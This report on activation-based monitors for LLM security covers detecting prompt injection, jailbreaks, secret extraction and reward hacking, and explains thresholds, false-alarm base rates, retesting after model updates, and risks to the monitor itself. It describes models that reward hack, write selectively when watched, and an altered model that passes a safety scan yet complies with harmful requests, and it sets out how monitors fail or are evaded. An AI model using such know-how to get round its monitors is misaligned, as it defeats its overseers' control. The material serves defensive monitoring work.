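Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reads activations without access to the model it protects. According to Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, the company runs each prompt through a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B and applies a linear classifier to that model's activations. These activations show how Llama processes the prompt, but give no information about how the customer's own model processes it. If an attacker writes in a code that the customer's larger model can decode and Llama can't, this approach loses the main advantage of reading activations.

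But it works with any model, including one behind a closed API. The table shows the company's own results. Each row gives the percentage of malicious inputs caught, except the last, which gives the percentage of harmless business requests wrongly flagged.

| Type of input | Prompt-Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | Zenity, low threshold | Zenity, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
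| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.2 | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| Hidden instructions in emails, code and tables | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 66.7 | 53.1 |
| Hidden instructions in tool results | – | – | 21.5 | 99.2 | 91.5 |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 79.2 | 68.7 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

The first two columns are for guard models from Meta. For each type of attack, Zenity trained its classifier without the dataset used to test it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), Zenity's paper on the work, calls this leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. It is harder than the usual test, which uses held-back examples from the training datasets, so the figures are more believable than many vendors' claims.

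When asked whether a text was malicious, Llama recognised only 7.1% of the instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The classifier, which reads the same model's activations, caught 53.1% even at the high threshold. Zenity suggests that the model understands that something is wrong but has trouble expressing it. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had learned from many labelled examples while Llama had only a prompt, though both explanations may be true.

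In Zenity's own table, Llama caught 85.2% of harmful requests when asked, more than the classifier did at either threshold. This contradicts Zenity's claim that asking the model is worse in every category.

The false alarms are the main obstacle. At the high threshold, the classifier would flag 3,700 of every 100,000 harmless requests. Zenity accepts that this is too many for a classifier used alone and recommends it as one stage of a larger system. Anthropic's much lower figure comes from a two-stage system that screens for a narrow set of subjects, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's probe is better.

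Zenity offers a second classifier that explains alarms using sparse autoencoder features, with descriptions such as "roleplay requests" or questions about making dangerous chemicals. A customer can learn why the system flagged a conversation without giving Zenity the transcript. The features still reveal what the conversation was about, so the customer should treat them as sensitive too.

### Monitoring for misbehaviour by the model

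Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, also uses probes to detect misbehaviour that comes from the model itself rather than from the person writing the text. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company says that a clear signal in the activations accompanies this behaviour, and that its probes can detect it in real time and at scale.

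Text is a less reliable guide to this kind of threat. Developers often look for cheating in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models can be selective about what they write if they suspect someone is watching. A team that follows NCC Group's advice and lists the model as a potential attacker could reasonably add a probe for cheating. The probe would do little against prompt injection, where the model may have no reason to cheat because it is following what it takes to be its user's instructions.

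Goodfire has since also used such signals in training, to reward models for solving problems in the right way. Booth reports that the company has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. A developer that uses a probe in training should monitor with a different one, because the model may have learned to satisfy the first probe without changing the behaviour.

### Who can monitor activations, and what other customers can ask for

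Only parties with an R in the activations column of the access table can use a probe on the model itself. These are mainly developers that serve their own models and companies that host open weights. For many of these hosts, starting from GAVEL's published code and example texts would take less work than building a detector from scratch. A company that pays a third party to host an open model would need the host's cooperation to use a probe.

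A monitor is a new component that reads every customer's activations, so it needs its own row in the access table. It only needs to read them. If the team gives it access through a general debugging hook, the same hook may also let someone change activations, as in the attack that swaps them between requests. A monitor also doesn't need to store activations. Anthropic's monitor carries a single number from one token to the next, and for training, Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations than to move them in and out of storage. An operator that does the same avoids creating a store of sensitive data that it would have to protect.

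Customers of a closed API can't read activations at all. They can run a separate open model as Zenity does, on their own machines or through a vendor, and otherwise depend on the supplier. A customer in this position could ask:

- Which harms does the monitor cover? Anthropic trained the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to detect help with weapons. A company whose email assistant follows a hidden instruction to forward the inbox should not expect that system to notice.
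- What share of traffic like ours does it flag? The average for all customers may be a poor guide for a university chemistry department, given the probe's false alarms on scientific requests.
- Do we receive a signal when it flags something? A customer that only sees a refusal can't tell an attack from an ordinary error, and can't use the alarm to hold back an agent's next action.
- Who has attacked it, for how long, and was that before or after the latest change to the model?
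- What does the supplier store? The answer should cover activations, scores and flagged conversations, with a date for deleting each.

A large customer could also ask the supplier to train a probe on the customer's own labelled examples and return only the probe's score. The supplier would keep its weights and activations private, and the customer would get a monitor for its own risks, such as hidden instructions in insurance claims. Both sides would have to assume an attacker might exploit the score, because anyone who can see it can rewrite an attack until the score falls.

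## Setting alarm thresholds and testing an activation monitor

A probe produces a score, and the operator decides how high that score must be to set off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless work. The right choice depends largely on how rare attacks are and what happens after an alarm, so a threshold that suits one service may be useless for another.

### Google's test of probes on Gemini

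*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such misuse is hard to detect because a request to attack a server can look much like a request to defend one. These probes score only the user's input, unlike Anthropic's probe, which scores Claude's answer as it appears.

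The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them very long. They used a second set of prompts to choose the threshold and a third to measure the errors. The sets also contained different kinds of prompts. For example, none of the ordinary harmless prompts used to choose the threshold involved coding, but all of those in the final test did. The researchers dropped 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts because the same underlying requests appeared in the training data.

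To choose the threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

loss = (sum of weight × error rate) / (sum of weights)

The researchers weight the false positive rate on ordinary prompts at 50 and the false negative rate at 5. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if the false negative rate falls by more than 1 percentage point for each 0.1-point rise in the false positive rate. In scoring the final test, they also weighted false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2, which they consider more acceptable.

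They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the threshold data. The table compares the simplest design with the design they selected for further study and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to classify the prompts.

| Test prompts | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
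| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Cybersecurity conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Conversations | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
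| Automated red-teaming | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Kramár and colleagues' main results give missed attacks a weight of 5, and the language model Flash has a lower weighted error than the selected probe, at 2.04% against 2.64%. This conflicts with their statement elsewhere that their probes outperform language models. Under an earlier weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1, the same probe design has the lower error, at 0.88% against 1.32%. A team should therefore decide how heavily to weight missed attacks before it compares monitors. Price may determine the choice anyway, since the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

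The selected probe did worst on automated red-teaming, in which another model prepared the attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, so a threat model should not rely on a probe alone to stop an attacker who adjusts to the defence.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

The averaged linear probe scores every token and takes the mean. In a long prompt, a few suspicious tokens then count for almost nothing. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. If there are 30 other tokens, the mean is

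(20 × 5 − 30) / 50 = 1.4

and a probe with a threshold of 0 flags the prompt. If there are 9,980 other tokens, the mean is

(20 × 5 − 9,980) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99

and the probe passes it, although the request is the same. The study's long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and its long attack prompts came from a similar process. At that length the dilution is far worse than in this example.

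The selected design slides a window of 10 tokens along the prompt, calculates an average within each window, and keeps the highest one:

score = highest value of (sum of α(j)·v(j)) / (sum of α(j))

Both sums cover the 10 tokens in the window, where v(j) is the score of token j and α(j) is a weight the probe has learned, so that informative tokens count for more. With equal weights, the highest-scoring window in the example scores 5 in both prompts, and adding harmless text can't lower that score.

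When a monitor scores a prompt by its highest average over any ten-token window, a longer prompt can score higher because each extra window is another chance for a false alarm. Using the single highest token score instead makes this worse, since one odd token usually can't raise an average of ten very far. One single-token variant caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

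Training on long prompts also works. A probe trained this way missed 1.34% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory.

### Sending doubtful prompts to a second model

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides on the rest. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, every prompt with a high probe score goes to the second stage.

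The best version had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main chart, or about 3% according to an appendix. The researchers report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending it about 2% of prompts. The size of the improvement is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap.

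Google has deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. The error rates in the table come from the study's test sets, so they don't measure the live system's performance.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, 100 of which are attacks, and its monitor has the same error rates as the selected probe had on short prompts. Those were a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 8.58%.

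- Attacks caught: 100 × (1 − 0.0858) ≈ 91
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 6,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 91 / (91 + 6,999) ≈ 1.3%

Only about one alarm in 78 is real, because harmless prompts outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1. If 1% of prompts were attacks, the same probe would catch about 9,142 of them and raise about 6,930 false alarms, so 57% of its alarms would be real. To judge how trustworthy an alarm is, a buyer therefore needs to estimate how common attacks are in its own traffic, as well as knowing the supplier's error rates.

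Raising the threshold helps, but most alarms would still be false. With the earlier weighting, the same design flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts and missed 16.71% of short attacks. In the example, it would raise about 2,100 false alarms and catch 83 attacks, so 3.8% of alarms would be real.

Whether this false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm suspends an account, about 7,000 wrongful suspensions per million prompts would be intolerable. But if an alarm only sends the prompt to a second model, that model reads just 0.7% of the traffic, so the false alarms add little computation.

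The second stage then has to remove nearly all of them. The table shows the result if this stage keeps 91.42% of the attacks it receives, which is Flash's detection rate on short attacks.

| Share of the probe's false alarms that the second stage also flags | False alarms left | Attacks left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 6,999 | 91 | 1.3% |
| 14.09% | 986 | 84 | 7.8% |
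| 1.2% | 84 | 84 | 50% |
| 0.3% | 21 | 84 | 80% |

Flash flags 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.09% of harmless cybersecurity questions. The prompts that reach the second stage already looked suspicious to the probe, so they probably resemble the cybersecurity questions more than ordinary short prompts. Operators should measure the second stage on prompts that the first stage flagged, because its performance on ordinary traffic would be misleading.

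A second stage also can't catch the nine attacks the probe missed, which is a reason to set the first threshold low and accept more false alarms there, as Anthropic does.

### Why a good test score can make a bad alarm

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases across all possible thresholds, while an operator uses only one or two of them.

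Suppose an operator tests a probe on 100 harmless prompts and 10 attacks. Eight harmless prompts score above every attack, and the other 92 score below every attack. The AUROC is high, at 0.92. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless prompts, the threshold has to be above some of those eight scores. It is then also above every attack's score, so the probe catches none of them.

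*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports tests of monitors that used an agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out an instruction injected into a tool result. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across the attempts. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction at least once.

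Part of the problem was a change in what the numbers counted. The AUROC treated every attempt separately, but the false alarm limit applied to a whole case, and a case with ten attempts has ten chances to set off an alarm. If each chance has a false positive rate of p and the chances are independent, the rate for n chances is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An event with a 5% probability at each opportunity has a 40% probability of happening at least once in ten independent opportunities, and 64% in twenty. If the opportunities aren't independent, that probability can be anywhere from p to n × p, capped at 100%, where p is the probability at each opportunity and n is the number of opportunities. Similarly, a monitor that checks an agent at every step with a 0.7% false positive rate would interrupt about 13% of harmless 20-step tasks if the steps are independent. If a person has to deal with each interrupted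 task, the operator should set the false positive limit per task rather than per step.

The operator also needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold reliably. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, where multiple steps from one task don't count as independent cases. The chance that the true false positive rate is above a limit α is at most (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, the operator needs at least 59 cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. At the same confidence level, a limit of 0.7% requires 427 cases and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

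Gao ran into this problem when testing a monitor on a web-browsing agent, with only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. That was too few for a false positive limit of either 5% or 10%, so the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

Even with enough data, a threshold can fail if live traffic differs from the data used to set it. In the prompt injection test, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds that would limit false alarms to 10%. The main activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%), and a version that also used the text did so in 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same population as the original 100, the activation monitor would have raised at least this many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time.

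False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of case, which an average doesn't show. In the same test, a text-only monitor at the 5% setting flagged 2.67% of harmless cases overall, but 14.29% of those involving Slack, the workplace messaging service. The overall rate would have been very misleading for a company that mostly uses Slack.

These results don't show that activation monitors generally fail. In a test on high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2%. In a test on predicting refusals, it raised detection from 61.3% to 71.9%. In the prompt injection test, activations did not improve on the text. That test also had 38 harmful cases, below the planned minimum of 40, and Gao used one fairly small model and one type of attack. The paper is better evidence about how to test a monitor than about how often monitors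 fail.

### Retesting after the model changes

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, and an update can change what those activations mean. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Duan made 2,520 comparisons across layers, updates and repeated training runs.

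Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Others trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a sharp drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Sharp drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Adapter, loaded separately | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
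| Adapter, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Adapter trained on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Sharp drops also depended on the type of probe, occurring in 57% of comparisons for personal information probes but only 8% for refusal probes.

AUROC can understate the damage. For the harmful-request probes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. After any fine-tuning, a team should therefore repeat its test at the threshold it uses. It should also run at least a quick check after quantisation.

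Most of the affected probes were repairable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a calculation that converts the new activations into the old form, which the original probe can then read. This repaired all 111 damaged probes tested, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost performance or scored above 0.70. The method needs activations from both versions, so an operator should keep the old model until the new monitor has passed its tests. The results come from models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and may not hold for much larger ones.

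Conversely, a model's behaviour can change while its activations look much the same. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) tested a scanner that looks for signs of safety training in activations. One altered version of Llama 3.1 8B appeared normal in the scan but complied with nearly all of the harmful test requests. A model's behaviour therefore needs retesting after an update, even if the probe still passes its test.

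### The monitor as a target

Monitoring gives the operator new data and new code to protect. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk while developing a probe that reads a single layer, because this makes it much faster to try new designs. Researchers have recovered users' text from cached keys and values, and saved activations probably carry a similar risk, since the model computes them from the same text. If the training data includes real conversations, the saved activations need the same access rules and deletion dates as the conversations. Gao likewise calls for access control and minimal retention for monitoring logs.

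The code that reads activations may also be able to change them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang et al., 2026) presents an IBM plug-in for the vLLM serving software. One of its uses is a probe that estimates whether an agent's next action follows an injected instruction. The plug-in can also save captured states to disk and steer the model, and a request can override the steering vector, its strength and the layers it affects.

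Ko and colleagues present these as features, and the risk is an inference from how they work. If an operator's public interface let customers control those settings, an ordinary customer could have write access to activations (a W in the access table). An operator that only wants to monitor should install only the part that captures activations, not the part that steers, and reject any such settings in customers' requests.

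Attackers may also want to steal the probe. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which attackers who knew about a defence got past most existing guardrails. This suggests that an attacker with the probe's parameters and threshold would be better prepared than one who only knows that a probe exists. Live scores could help an attacker for the same reason, so the operator should limit who can see them. A leaked probe is much easier to replace than leaked model weights, but a new probe trained on the same examples might behave much like the old one. The operator should therefore add new examples and test whether the replacement makes different mistakes.

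### A checklist for judging a monitor

1. What does the score predict, and when? Detecting an injected instruction is different from predicting that the agent will follow it, and an alarm is of little use if it arrives after the action.
2. What are the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use? An AUROC alone is not an acceptable answer.
3. Do those rates apply to a token, a prompt or a whole task? For an agent, ask for the share of harmless tasks that the monitor would interrupt.
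4. How many alarms would there be each day on your own traffic, and how many would be real? Work this out for several guesses about how common attacks are.
5. How many independent harmless cases support the threshold? A 5% limit needs at least 59, and a 0.1% limit needs nearly 3,000.
6. Did the final test use prompts unlike those used for training and for setting the threshold? It should include very long prompts and conversations if your users produce them.
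7. Does the monitor beat a text classifier that has the same information, and by enough to justify the extra work?
8. Which customers, subjects or tools account for most of the false alarms?
9. How well does the second stage do on prompts that the first stage has flagged, and what happens to a prompt if the second stage is slow or unavailable?
10. Have people who knew how the monitor works tried to get past it? Ask for the results separately from those on fixed test sets.
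11. Which version of the model did the test use, and who has to repeat it after an update? Fine-tuning should trigger a full retest.
12. What can the monitoring code read, change and save? Each saved item needs an owner and a deletion date, and the operator needs a plan for replacing the probe if it leaks.
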